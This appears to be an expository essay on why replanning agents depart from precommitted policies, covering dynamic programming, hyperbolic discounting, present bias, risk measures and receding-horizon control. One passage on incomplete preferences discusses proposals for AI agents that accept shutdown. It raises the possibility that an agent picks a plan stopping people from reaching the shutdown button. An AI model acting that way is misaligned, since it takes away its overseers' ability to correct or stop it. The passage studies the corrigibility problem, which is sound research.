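# When Replanning Agents Depart from the Policy They Would Have Fixed in Advance

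## Fixed policies, replanning, and when the two agree

An agent that acts over many steps can settle in advance what it will do in every situation it might meet, or it can decide again each time it acts. Economists, control engineers, philosophers and computer scientists have all studied the difference, usually under different names. It matters for a household saving for retirement, a clinic scheduling patients, and a software agent working on a task that takes days. Under ideal conditions, both approaches produce the same behaviour. Real agents often don't meet those conditions, and an agent that keeps replanning may then do something it would have ruled out at the start.

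A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every history it might observe, where a history is the record of its actions and observations so far (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, 2018). Working systems rarely use the whole history. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that keeps an internal state, updates it after each observation and feeds it to the policy.

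An *open-loop plan* is a fixed sequence of actions, such as left, right, right, stop. Unlike a policy, it cannot vary with what the agent observes along the way. *Replanning* means solving the decision problem again from the current situation and acting on the new solution. *Divergence* is a difference between what the initially chosen policy prescribes and what the replanning agent does in the same situation.

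### The bridge example

A driver has to cross a river. The bridge is open with probability 0.7. Taking it is worth 10 if it is open and 0 if it is closed, and a detour is worth 6 either way. The driver will see whether the bridge is open before choosing a road.

| Way of deciding | Bridge open (0.7) | Bridge closed (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop plan: bridge | 10 | 0 | 7 |
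| Open-loop plan: detour | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Policy: bridge if open, otherwise detour | 10 | 6 | 8.8 |
| Look, then replan | 10 | 6 | 8.8 |

Replanning beats the best open-loop plan by 1.8. It beats the policy by nothing at all.

The 1.8 is the value of looking, because with probability 0.3 the driver finds the bridge closed and collects 6 instead of 0. More generally, if the bridge is open with probability p, looking is worth the smaller of 4p and 6(1 − p). This value peaks at 2.4 when p is 0.6 and is zero when the driver already knows whether the bridge is open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* credits I. J. Good with the general theorem, from 1967, that an expected-utility maximiser who updates beliefs in the standard Bayesian way will always want free evidence before choosing. A policy can use that evidence just as well as a replanner can, because a policy can depend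 on what the agent sees.

The two comparisons are easy to confuse. Suppose an observer has written down "take the bridge" as the driver's plan. On three days in ten the driver will take the detour instead. The policy also prescribes the detour on those days, so the driver hasn't diverged from it, and the observer can't conclude from the broken plan that replanning agents are either unreliable or especially adaptive.

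The same mistake can occur in arguments against commitment. Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, warn that an agent committed to its initial plan will suffer when a random environment departs from what the agent anticipated, especially over a long horizon. That warning fairly applies to an open-loop plan, or to a policy built on a wrong model. It does not apply to a full policy built on a correct model, which already specifies what to do whatever happens in the environment, so randomness is not in itself a reason to abandon that policy.

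In *Dynamic Consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010) illustrate the distinction in control theory with a manager who must run down or build up a stock over several periods at least cost. If the manager solves the problem once for a sequence of decisions, and the model of the stock is exact, that sequence stays optimal at every later date. If a small disturbance makes tomorrow's stock differ from the prediction, a new solution will generally differ from the old sequence. But if the manager had solved for decision rules that take the current stock as an input, those rules would remain optimal at every later date, whatever the stock turned out to be.

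### The principle of optimality

The result behind this goes back to the mathematician Richard Bellman. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) pointed out that all but small problems with many stages have too many possible courses of action to list them all, work out the return from each, and pick the largest. With two actions and two possible observations at each of ten steps, there are only 1,024 open-loop plans. But a policy must fix an action at 1,023 points, one for each possible sequence of observations so far, so there are 2^1023 policies, or about 9 × 10^307.

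Bellman's way out was to ask only for the best decision now, given the current state. What makes this legitimate is the *principle of optimality*: whatever the starting state and the opening decisions, what is left of an optimal policy must itself be optimal for the state that those decisions led to. In symbols, if V(h) is the best expected utility obtainable after history h, then

V(h) = max over actions a of E[ r + V(h, a, o) ],

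where r is the immediate reward, o is the next observation, and E averages over what might happen. The agent works backwards from the last step. In the ten-step problem this takes one comparison at each of about 350,000 histories of actions and observations, which is no trouble for a computer.

The principle gives a benchmark for replanning, and the derivation is short. Write V(π, h) for the expected utility of following policy π from history h onwards. Let π* be the best policy at the start, and let h be a history that π* reaches with some probability p greater than zero. Now suppose that, from h, another policy σ would do better. Build a hybrid that follows π* everywhere except after h, where it switches to σ. Nothing changes on any path that avoids h, so

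V(hybrid, start) − V(π*, start) = p × [V(σ, h) − V(π*, h)] > 0.

But then π* was not the best policy at the start, which contradicts the assumption. So no such σ exists, and an agent that solves the problem again at h can't do better than continuing with π*. In the bridge example, let h be the sight of a closed bridge. A policy that drove toward the closed bridge anyway would fall short of the hybrid by 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, as before.

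The agent may, however, find something equally good. Bellman noted that the optimal value is unique but the optimal policy need not be. When options tie, a replanner can depart from π* and still expect the same utility. This is harmless as long as the problem has a last step. Without one, an agent indifferent between collecting a prize today and tomorrow can put it off forever, even though each postponement is tied for best.

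The proof also doesn't cover histories that π* never reaches. A policy can prescribe bad actions at those histories and still be the best policy as judged from the start, because it never takes those actions. A policy computed by working backwards avoids this problem, because the recursion picks the best action at every history, including those the policy never reaches.

### What the benchmark assumes

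So replanning reproduces the optimal policy, except where options tie, provided that five conditions hold. The derivation uses all five, and the failure of any one could explain why a replanning agent departs from its policy.

1. The objective is *time-consistent*: the policy that ranks best at the start still ranks best at every later point. The derivation used one and the same V at the start and at h. If the agent at h weighs outcomes differently from the way it weighed them beforehand, or if someone has given it a new objective in the meantime, σ can look better at h and worse from the start, and the contradiction disappears.

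2. The agent optimises exactly, and it optimises over policies. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead, as in receding-horizon control, can fail to see that π* is still best. A less obvious failure is to solve for an open-loop plan at every step. Suppose the driver, well before the river, passes a side road worth 7.5 for certain. A planner that compares fixed sequences values driving on at 7 and turns off. A planner that compares policies values driving on at 8.8 and keeps going. Both of them replan, but only one matches the optimal policy.

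3. The initial choice and all the later ones use the same model of the world, and the model is correct. These are separate requirements. An agent that kept the same wrong model throughout, and updated it only in the ways the model itself foresaw, would usually agree with its initial policy, and the two would be wrong together. Divergence appears when the agent revises its model in a way that the initial policy made no provision for.

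4. The agent has *perfect recall*. At h it still has everything it observed on the way there, or a summary that serves as well. What counts as a good enough summary depends on the problem. Carpentier and colleagues show that if the manager must also satisfy a constraint on the probability of some final outcome, the current stock is no longer enough to go on. Fresh solutions based on the stock alone then conflict with the original one, and a richer state variable restores the agreement.

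5. The environment reacts only to the agent's actions. Replacing π* with σ after h left everything before h as it was. If another party can predict the policy, the replacement may change what that party does earlier on, and the probability p shifts with it. Everitt and colleagues call the usual assumption *dualism*. It suits a program playing chess. It suits an agent less well when others can read its source code.

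### Strotz's consumer and Ulysses

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) asked what an agent does when its objective is not time-consistent, using the example of a consumer who has a fixed stock to use up over a period and may reconsider at any date. The example involves no risk, and the consumer learns nothing new. The consumer will still generally abandon the original plan, simply because they now judge it from a later date. The exception, which Strotz named the harmony case, depends on how the consumer discounts the future.

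Strotz's *spendthrift* does not notice the conflict. At each review, the spendthrift picks the plan that now looks best and follows it until the next review. Actual consumption therefore consists of the first parts of many plans and may match none of them. The spendthrift is a *naive replanner*, an agent that replans at each step and wrongly assumes it will carry out its current plan. Lesmana and Pun observe that when the principle of optimality fails, behaviour built up this way generally has no theoretical guarantee.

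A consumer who does notice can try to *precommit*, by removing later options or attaching a penalty to them. Strotz took his academic salary in twelve instalments rather than nine, though he could have earned interest on the earlier money. He wondered why people do not precommit far more, and suggested that uncertainty was the reason. People do not know what they will want later or what opportunities will come up, so they will give something up to keep their options open.

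A consumer who cannot precommit can still use what Strotz called consistent planning. This *sophisticated planner* treats its own future disobedience as a constraint, alongside the budget, and chooses the best plan among those it will actually follow. Lesmana and Pun describe this plan as an equilibrium in a game between the agent's successive selves, in which no self gains by deviating.

Philosophers after Strotz introduced the *resolute agent*, which carries out its initial policy because it adopted that policy, without an external device to enforce it. Strotz's precommitter can behave the same way but needs the device. Both agents fix a policy in advance and follow it even where a fresh choice would differ, which is *precommitment* in the broad sense.

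The standard illustration is Ulysses and the Sirens, an episode of the *Odyssey* from which Strotz also took an epigraph. Ulysses must sail past the Sirens, whose song makes sailors want to stay with them for good. He would most like to sail past unbound and get home. His second choice is to get home tied to the mast, with some humiliation, and his last is to stay on the island. We can assign these outcomes the payoffs from the bridge, which were 10, 6 and 0.

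A naive Ulysses sees that sailing unbound and then continuing home is worth 10, so he sets off unbound, but he hears the song, stays, and gets 0. A sophisticated Ulysses predicts that he would stay, so he rules out the 10 as unattainable, orders the crew to tie him up, and gets 6. A resolute Ulysses would sail unbound, hear the song, keep going because that was the plan, and get 10.

That last case illustrates resoluteness but does little to support it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory, resolute choice differs from sophisticated choice only under conditions that Ulysses does not meet, because the song changes his attitudes. The encyclopedia's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the dispute over whether resoluteness is rational even where those conditions hold.

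Comparing Ulysses with the driver, though, shows why nobody can recommend either replanning or precommitment in every case. Keeping the choice open is worth 1.8 to the driver, but it leaves Ulysses 6 worse off by the preferences he starts with. The payoffs are the same in both stories, but the driver learns a fact before choosing, whereas Ulysses's preferences change.

The sophisticated Ulysses is also hard to assess from outside, because he does exactly what he planned to do. An overseer who looked only for broken plans would find none, even though Ulysses gets 4 less than he would have under the policy he would have chosen if he could have trusted himself to follow it.

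### Bounded agents

A *bounded agent* has limited computation, memory or knowledge, as every real agent does. Each limit can break one of the benchmark's assumptions. An agent with limited computation may not optimise exactly, one with limited memory may lack perfect recall, and one with limited knowledge may have an incorrect model.

Limited computation also makes it unclear what "the policy fixed in advance" refers to. If the ten-step problem is extended to a hundred steps, there are more than 10^59 histories, too many for even Bellman's recursion to visit unless a compact state can stand in for the history. An agent facing a long task will therefore seldom have a complete optimal policy to depart from. It may have a rough one, computed by spreading its effort over many situations, most of which will never arise. Replanning lets it concentrate on the situation that did arise, but introduces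 new errors each time it plans. For such an agent, the benchmark no longer implies that the rough policy and replanning will agree, and it gives no basis for predicting which will do better when they disagree.

An agent may not only have wrong probabilities but also have never conceived of some possible state or outcome. Decision theorists call this *unawareness*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory distinguishes agents who suspect that they are missing something from agents who do not. An agent that suspects this can hold something in reserve, or give its policy a catch-all instruction such as "stop and ask". Neither kind of agent can plan a specific action for a history it has never thought of.

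## Check the objective for reversals over time

An objective that is not time-consistent will make even a perfect planner with a perfect model abandon its plan, so the objective is the first thing to check. A direct test starts with the policy that scores best at the outset and a situation it may lead to, then compares two scores for each way of continuing from there. The first score evaluates the whole policy from the outset, with that continuation included. The second is the score the agent will give the continuation on arrival. If a continuation other than the policy's own scores best on arrival, a replanner will switch to it.

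Nobody can do this for every situation in a large problem, but there are shortcuts for three common kinds of objective.

| Objective | Test | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum of rewards | Compare the relative weights of two future dates, now and later | Geometric discounting; weights attached to calendar dates | Hyperbolic discounting; present bias |
| Score adjusted for risk | Try to work out the score backwards, one step at a time | Expected utility of the final outcome; nested risk measures | Mean-variance; conditional value at risk |
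| Incomplete preferences | Look for a series of permissible choices that ends in something worse than an option the agent passed up | Choice among whole plans, with a memory of past options | Choice one step at a time |

Failing a test means that the agent will reverse in some problem, though not necessarily in the one at hand.

### Discounting

A discounted objective multiplies each future reward by a weight and adds up the results. Write d(k, t) for the weight that the agent, at time k, gives to a reward arriving at time t. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, let the whole schedule of weights change as the agent ages. They count the schedules as time-consistent if, in every environment, the agent's best policy at one time is still its best policy at any later time. They prove that this holds exactly when, for each k, there is a number α(k) such that

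d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t) for every t ≥ k.

So the remaining weights may all grow or shrink together as time passes, but their proportions must stay the same.

One direction of the proof is short. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies the value of every policy by that number, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. For the other direction, consider an environment with a single choice, between a reward r₁ at time t₁ and a reward r₂ at time t₂. The agent's choice depends only on how the ratio of the two rewards compares with the ratio of the two weights. If the ratio of the weights at time k differed from the ratio at time 1, we could pick rewards whose ratio fell in between, and the agent would choose one reward at time 1 and the other at time k. A time-consistent agent must therefore keep the same ratio for every pair of dates, which is what the formula requires.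 (Dates with zero weight need a separate check, but they cause no trouble.)

Strotz's harmony case follows almost at once. Suppose that weights depend on delay alone. At time 2, a reward arriving at t + 1 is as far off as a reward arriving at t was at time 1, so d(2, t + 1) = d(1, t). By the theorem, d(2, t + 1) also equals α(2) × d(1, t + 1). Putting the two together,

d(1, t + 1) = d(1, t) / α(2).

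Geometric discounting, which economists usually call exponential, makes each weight the same fraction of the one before it. It is the only discounting rule based on delay alone that passes the check for reversals.

The restriction to delay matters because any schedule of weights is time-consistent if the agent assigns them to dates at the start and never changes them. For example, an agent that counts all rewards equally up to a fixed date and ignores everything after it also passes. An agent that always counts only the next few steps fails, and Lattimore and Hutter describe one with a two-step window that puts off its reward forever.

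The standard example of a reversal involves small sums of money. As Lattimore and Hutter note, many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but change their minds 30 days later, when the choice is between $100 today and $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight falls with delay t as 1/(1 + κt), reproduces this. With κ = 0.25 per day, the values are:

| | $100 on day 30 | $110 on day 31 |
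|---|---|---|
| Seen from day 0 | 100/8.5 = 11.76 | 110/8.75 = 12.57 |
| Seen from day 30 | 100 | 110/1.25 = 88 |

The agent plans to wait but later chooses not to, even though it learns nothing in between. The two options tie on day 24, and by day 25 its preference has reversed, so anyone who asked it then would know that it would not follow the plan.

From day 0, the weight on day 31 is 97% of the weight on day 30. By day 30 it is 80%, so any later prize between about $103 and $125 produces a reversal. With a later prize of $130 the agent would wait as planned, and with one of $101 it would never have planned to wait. The harm an inconsistent objective does therefore depends on which trade-offs the environment offers. Lattimore and Hutter make a similar point about game-playing programs that search to a fixed depth, which are formally inconsistent. Serious trouble seems rare, presumably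 because few games have rewards arranged in a way that causes it.

Near-consistency is also good enough for many purposes. Let the loss be the value of the best initial policy minus the value of what the replanner actually does, both by the starting weights, with each reward between 0 and 1. Let D(j, k) be the sum, over all dates from the later of j and k onwards, of the absolute differences between the weights at time j and at time k. Then Lattimore and Hutter's bound is

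loss ≤ ε + D(1, T) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(T − 1, T),

where T is a time after which the initial policy has at most ε of expected value still to collect. Suppose that a task lasts a hundred steps and rounding errors put each weight off by up to a millionth. The loss is then at most about 0.01, or a hundredth of the largest reward available in a single step. Before using the bound, it is worth rescaling each later schedule to match the first as closely as possible, which doesn't affect the agent's choices. Without rescaling, geometric weights that restart from 1 at every step would give a large bound, although the true loss is zero.

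The bound grows with the length of the task, and so can the loss itself. Lattimore and Hutter construct a case in which any two schedules differ by only δ, yet the loss comes close to (T − 2)δ. An inconsistency too small to notice in a ten-step test may matter over ten thousand steps.

### How much present bias can cost

Present bias is a cruder departure from geometric discounting. The agent counts immediate costs in full and multiplies all later ones by the same factor β, which is less than 1. Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, study it by representing a task as a graph, where nodes are stages of progress and edges are actions with costs. The agent must get from a start node to a goal. A naive replanner finds the path whose total cost looks lowest from its current node, takes the first edge, and then searches again.

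In their opening example β is 1/2, and there are three routes.

| Route | Costs of the three steps | True total | As it looks from the start | As it looks from c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through a and b | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 | – |
| Through c and d | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 | 12 |
| Through c and e | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 | 10 |

The agent heads for c, planning to continue through d. Once at c, it goes to e instead, because that step has a low immediate cost and the high-cost step comes later. The total cost is 26, the highest of any route.

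The agent can also do much worse. Suppose a job costs 1 today and 90% more with each step of delay. With β still at 1/2, the agent values the cost of doing it today at 1 and tomorrow at 0.95, so it waits. Tomorrow both figures are 1.9 times as large, so it waits again. If the deadline falls after ten postponements, the job costs 613. In general, the ratio of actual to lowest possible cost can grow exponentially with the number of steps if each delay multiplies the job's cost by a factor between 1 and 1/β. Kleinberg and Oren adapted this example from a story by the economist George Akerlof, who kept putting off sending a parcel for months.

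They also prove that if the cost ratio is exponential in the number of nodes, the graph must contain a large *fan*, a chain of points that each have their own path to a common endpoint. To find the fan, one ignores the direction of the edges and may merge neighbouring nodes. *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (Tang, Teng and colleagues, 2014) gives an exact bound. If a graph contains no fan with k points on its chain, the cost ratio is at most β^(2 − k), and some graphs reach that figure. With β at 1/2 and no fan of five points, the agent's total cost is at most eight times the minimum. Someone designing a task for an agent with present bias should therefore look for long series of points at which the agent could either finish the task or put it off.

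An agent that may quit before reaching a final reward can also abandon a task after putting work into it. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student with β = 1/2 on a three-week course that requires two projects. A week takes 1 unit of effort with no project, 4 with one and 9 with both. The reward for finishing the course is worth 16, which she counts as 8. At the start, she plans to do one project in each of the last two weeks because that seems to take the least effort. After the first week, leaving both projects to the last week seems easier, at 5.5 against 6. In the last week, doing both would take 9 units of effort, more than the 8 she counts for the reward, so she drops out.

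Setting a deadline for the first project at the end of week two leads her to finish both projects, even though it only removes an option. No such restriction could help a time-consistent agent. Raising the reward to 18 would also work, but she would then do both projects in the last week.

Even if an overseer does not know an agent's β, the range of possible behaviour is limited. Kleinberg and Oren show that varying β from 0 to 1 produces no more distinct paths than the graph has edges. For a task of moderate size, the overseer could list them all.

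### Risk

An agent can also reverse its preference without discounting. Suppose it scores a plan by the mean of the outcome minus 0.045 times the variance. If a fair coin lands heads, the agent gets 10. If it lands tails, the agent chooses between a sure 4 and a gamble with equal chances of 10 and 0.

| | Sure 4 on tails | Gamble on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | mean 7, variance 9, score 6.60 | mean 7.5, variance 18.75, score 6.66 |
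| After tails | mean 4, variance 0, score 4 | mean 5, variance 25, score 3.88 |

The agent plans in advance to gamble, but after tails it takes the sure 4, even though tails was one of the two results it had planned for.

The variance before the toss has two parts, the variance expected to remain after the toss and the variance between the average results on heads and tails. Gambling adds 12.5 to the first part. It also raises the average result on tails from 4 to 5, closer to the 10 on heads, which cuts the second part from 9 to 6.25. Before the toss, this cut raises the agent's objective by 0.12, and without it the agent would have preferred the sure 4. After tails, the objective no longer includes the difference between the results on heads and tails, so the 0.12 disappears.

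The reversal occurs only if the coefficient on variance is between 0.04 and about 0.051. An agent with a higher coefficient takes the sure 4 at both times, and one with a lower coefficient gambles at both times.

Risk aversion does not cause the inconsistency here. An agent that maximises the expected value of a fixed utility function of its final outcome passes the test, however steeply the function penalises bad results. In the general formula that Lesmana and Pun use, inconsistency has two possible sources. Rewards may depend on the time or state at which the agent evaluates them, as with hyperbolic discounting, or the objective may apply a non-linear function to an expected value, as variance does by including the square of the mean.

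Conditional value at risk, a common measure in finance, is the average of the worst outcomes, up to some fixed share of the total probability. It has the same problem. Suppose the agent facing the same coin toss maximises the average of its worst half of outcomes. Before the toss, a plan to take the sure 4 scores 4. A plan to gamble scores 5, because its worst half consists of a one-in-four chance of 0 and an equal chance of 10. After tails, the worst half of the gamble is 0, so the agent prefers the sure 4. The preference reverses because "the worst half" refers to different outcomes at different times. Before the toss, it covers as much probability as tails, so the agent can judge the gamble by its average, but after tails it covers only the outcome of 0.

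Chow and Pavone's *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control* (2015) gives a case in which the reversal is certain. A system moves up or down twice, with a cost of 100 if the two moves differ. The probability of moving up is either 0.4 or 0.6, the same both times, and a cautious controller uses whichever gives the higher expected cost. Before the first move, both probabilities give an expected cost of 48. After the first move, whichever way it went, the worse probability gives 60. A controller that replans would therefore turn down a fixed cost of 50 before the first move, but would always prefer it afterwards.

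The remedy they use is to build the score up from the end. The controller applies a risk measure to the last step alone, from each situation in which it might then find itself. It treats the result as a known cost, applies a risk measure to the step before, and so on back to the start. If Z(k) is the cost at step k and ρ(k) is the one-step risk measure used there, the nested score is

Z(k) + ρ(k)[ Z(k+1) + ρ(k+1)[ Z(k+2) + … ] ].

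In the up-and-down example, the score is 60 after either first move, so it is also 60 before that move, and the agent prefers the fixed cost of 50 at both times. Chow and Pavone cite a theorem that, under weak assumptions, every time-consistent risk measure has this nested form. Someone who wants both consistency and a risk measure other than expected cost therefore has little choice but to use it.

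But nesting changes what the agent guards against. For a single fair toss, a measure that counts only the worst half of outcomes counts only the bad side. When that measure is nested over ten tosses, the score is the single worst of 1,024 outcomes. A designer who wanted moderate caution would have built a worst-case planner by accident, and would need a much milder measure at each step.

Ties between policies cause a smaller problem. Shapiro and Ugurlu (2018), in *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs*, construct an example with a severe branch that costs at least 4 and a mild branch in which the agent can spend 1 or 2. If the agent minimises the worst case, a policy that spends 2 in the mild branch still scores 4, so it ties for best at the start. A replanner that reaches the mild branch will spend only 1. They show that the same can happen with nested conditional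 value at risk. An overseer would see a departure from an optimal policy but should welcome it, because it lowers the cost. Computing the original policy backwards, from the last stage to the first, avoids this false alarm.

### Incomplete preferences

Discounted and risk-adjusted objectives give every plan a score. Some agents may instead have gaps, which are pairs of options where they neither prefer one to the other nor regard the two as equally good. In an example from *Why Not Subagents?*, an agent prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. No utility function can represent this, because if having no preference meant equal utility, pepperoni and mushroom would both equal anchovy and therefore each other, but the agent prefers pepperoni.

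Choosing one step at a time can then go wrong. Suppose the agent has a pepperoni pizza and someone offers to swap it for anchovy. The agent has no preference between the two, so it may accept or refuse. Someone then offers mushroom for the anchovy, and again the agent has no preference and may do either. If it accepts both swaps, it ends up with mushroom, which it likes less than the pepperoni it started with.

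Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proposes a rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, to prevent this. It builds on Strong Maximality, a rule for single choices from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under Bradley's rule, the agent discards every option it likes strictly less than some other, then any option it regards as exactly as good as a discarded one. Petersen applies this rule to whole plans and adds a condition about the past. The agent may pick a plan that is acceptable now only if no other such plan strictly beat it earlier.

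In the pizza example, the agent starts with three plans, which end in pepperoni, anchovy and mushroom. The mushroom plan loses to the pepperoni plan, so the agent drops it and picks either of the others. If it picks anchovy, pepperoni is no longer available when the offer of mushroom arrives. An agent that looked only at its current options would see nothing wrong with accepting, but the agent following Petersen's rule still refuses because pepperoni beat mushroom at the start.

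The rule requires that the agent's preferences contain no cycle in which each option is at least as good as the last and at least one is strictly better. Petersen proves that, without such cycles or uncertainty, a naive replanner's acceptable plans stay acceptable, and any plan it later finds acceptable was acceptable at the start. With uncertainty, the result still holds if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. A sophisticated planner using the rule doesn't need this last condition.

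Petersen defended a 2023 proposal by Elliott Thornley for AI agents that willingly shut down when someone presses a button. The proposal relies on gaps in the agent's preferences, and John Wentworth and David Lorell had argued that such gaps lead agents to pursue dominated strategies. The rule keeps agents from doing so, but once an agent has picked a plan, it carries the plan out just as an agent with complete preferences would. The gaps may then make no difference to anything an overseer sees.

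Petersen calls this the trammelling concern, and replies with the example of a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but this doesn't mean that it prefers hay, since it might have gone for the water. Petersen also proves that when an agent has not foreseen all its future options, repeated choice always leaves some sets of options over which it has no preference.

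This seems right about the agent's preferences, but it doesn't resolve the practical worry. If one of the plans the agent may pick at the start involves stopping people from reaching the button, the agent could pick that plan, so something other than the choice rule has to exclude it. The rule also requires more memory than complete preferences would, because an agent that forgot it had passed up the pepperoni could still end up with the mushroom.

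### What the remedies cost at the start

An agent with an inconsistent objective can precommit, plan around its own later choices, or adopt a different objective. We can compare these options by scoring their outcomes under the agent's initial objective.

Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which a precommitter, a naive replanner and a sophisticated planner get different results. The agent can take a reward of 4 now and nothing afterwards, or take 1 now and choose at the second step between 3 immediately and 1 followed by 3. Its starting weights for the three steps are 2, 1 and 2, so taking 4 scores 8, taking 1 and then 3 scores 5, and taking 1, 1 and 3 scores 9. But at the second step, its weights for the second and third rewards will be 3 and 1, and it will prefer the immediate 3, by 9 to 6. By the starting weights, the precommitter scores 9 because it sticks to the plan of taking 1,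 1 and 3. The naive replanner starts on the same plan but switches to the immediate 3 at the second step, and scores 5. The sophisticated planner foresees the switch, so it takes the 4 at the start and scores 8.

| Problem | Precommitment | Sophisticated planning | Naive replanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Hutter's three-step example | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| $100 on day 30 or $110 on day 31 | 12.57 | 11.76 | 11.76 |
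| Coin, mean minus 0.045 × variance | 6.66 | 6.60 | 6.60 |
| Coin, average of the worst half | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Sophistication helps in the top row because the agent can exit early. In the other rows it can foresee the reversal but cannot avoid it. The same is true in Kleinberg and Oren's graph. A sophisticated agent knows that going to c will lead it through e, which is the route with the highest total cost. It deliberately takes that route anyway, because from the start its perceived cost is 17, against 18 for the route through a.

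Precommitment can't score lower than sophisticated planning, because the precommitter chooses from all policies and the sophisticated planner chooses only from those it will later follow. The agent should bind itself to a policy only if doing so lowers its score by no more than the difference between the two columns. In the mean-variance row that difference is 0.06, which is hardly enough to justify the effort.

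Binding devices can also be hard to design. Tang and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to find which options to remove so that an agent with present bias reaches its goal, or to find the smallest total of intermediate rewards that would get it there. No known method solves all large instances of these problems quickly. Precommitment also doesn't correct a bias that the agent has at the start. In the graph, a precommitted agent would go through c and d at a true cost of 24 and miss the route that costs 20.

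Changing the objective can mean two different things. One is replacing it with a consistent objective, which can lose value by the original standard. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) compares objectives on a small grid with six targets at different distances. With hyperbolic discounting and no risk aversion, the best target is the nearest, which scores 10. With geometric discounting at 0.8 per step, the best is the next one out, which scores only 8.75 by the hyperbolic weights. A designer who switched to geometric discounting just for consistency would therefore lose an eighth of the original value. Nesting also loses value in the coin example, where the nested worst-half score makes the agent accept a sure 4 instead of 5.

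The other is to keep the original objective and have the agent always choose what is best for the total as judged from time zero. In Moghimi and colleagues' method, the agent does this by keeping track of the date and its accumulated rewards. This makes it possible to work backwards again, for general discount functions and a broad class of risk measures. An earlier method by other researchers used hyperbolic discounting with a policy that ignored the date. The version that takes the date into account learned faster and earned more in a small test environment, and also did better on Atari games.

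Anchoring can be as simple as keeping one number fixed. Dang and Chen (2026) explain in *Multi-period Mean-Buffered Probability of Exceedance in Defined Contribution Portfolio Optimization* that an investor who precommits to a policy based on mean and conditional value at risk behaves like one who penalises any shortfall below a fixed level of wealth. In the coin example, that level is 10. After tails, the sure 4 falls short by 6 and the gamble by 5 on average, so an agent that minimises the expected shortfall will gamble as planned, however often it replans. For mean-variance, the agent can instead minimise the expected squared distance from a fixed target, which is about 18.6 in the coin example. Neither method makes the agent do worse on its starting objective, but the agent has to remember the number and not recalculate it.

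Dang and Chen also describe what happens when the investor does recalculate and plans for it, as a sophisticated planner would. Earlier studies of retirement saving found that the resulting *equilibrium policies* for mean and conditional value at risk hardly respond to the investor's wealth, and do little better than a constant split between shares and safe assets. This happens because each later self resets the threshold for a bad outcome to suit its current wealth.

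Dang and Chen tested a measure defined as the share of worst outcomes whose average equals a fixed disaster level in dollars. Using parameters fitted to 88 years of US market data, they found that the measure's equilibrium policies stayed close to its precommitted ones. For the same mean wealth, these equilibrium policies gave better results in both tails than those for conditional value at risk, but a noticeably lower median. The loss from sophisticated planning therefore depends heavily on how far later selves can move the reference point under the chosen objective.

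Lesmana and Pun favour equilibrium policies partly because an agent can compute them backwards, whereas precommitted policies are often hard to find once Bellman's principle fails. Huang, Yu and Zhang (2026) give this argument qualified support in *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency*. They study an algorithm that repeatedly updates a policy based on its results. With a time-inconsistent objective, an update may lower the policy's value, so the usual proof of convergence fails. They prove that the algorithm converges anyway, and exponentially fast, when the agent knows the dynamics, does not control how noisy they are, and gets a bonus for randomising its actions.

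Guo, Huang and Yu (2026) drop these restrictions in *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* and train an agent from experience alone. After 10,000 episodes, their agent closely matched the known solution of a mean-variance problem. In a second problem, with non-geometric discounting, the learned policies also came close to the theoretical solution, but they varied noticeably more between training runs than policies trained with geometric discounting.

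It isn't always clear what an equilibrium policy guarantees. Lattimore and Hutter prove that one always exists in discrete time under mild conditions, but there may be several with different values. One of their examples has two, worth 1/2 and 2/3 to the first self. They regard this as another reason to use time-consistent discounting. In continuous time, according to *Variance strikes back* (Possamaï and Rossato, 2025), the most common definition of equilibrium rules out gains from deviating only to a first approximation, so the agent may still be tempted to deviate. A stricter definition removes the temptation, but policies that satisfy it don't always exist.

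Where anchoring is possible, it looks like the best of these remedies when judged by the starting objective. An anchored agent can still take in new information and replan at every step, but it always evaluates the results by that objective. Whether this is desirable depends on whether the starting objective was right, and it may not have been for a person with present bias or an agent trained to imitate one.

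## Check the planner: short horizons and approximate search

An agent with a time-consistent objective and a correct model can still depart from its plan if it lacks the computing power to search every possible future. It has to look only a fixed number of steps ahead or try only some of the ways to continue. Each time it replans, it searches a different set of possible futures, so the new plan may contradict the old one.

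### The receding-horizon loop

The usual way to look a fixed number of steps ahead is *receding-horizon control*, which engineers also call model predictive control. Pannek and Worthmann (2011), in *Reducing the Prediction Horizon in NMPC*, describe it as three steps, which the agent repeats for as long as it runs:

1. Observe the current state and find the N actions with the lowest predicted total cost over the next N steps.
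2. Carry out the first of these actions.
3. Move the window forward by one step and start again from the new state.

After executing the first action of an N-action plan, the agent discards the other N − 1 actions and replans. *AdaReP* (2026) describes a variant in which the agent executes the first m actions before replanning. If m equals N, the agent executes every plan in full.

The *predicted trajectory* is the series of states that the agent expects when it makes a plan. The *executed trajectory* is the series it actually passes through as it follows parts of many plans. The two can differ even if the model is exact and the environment is deterministic.

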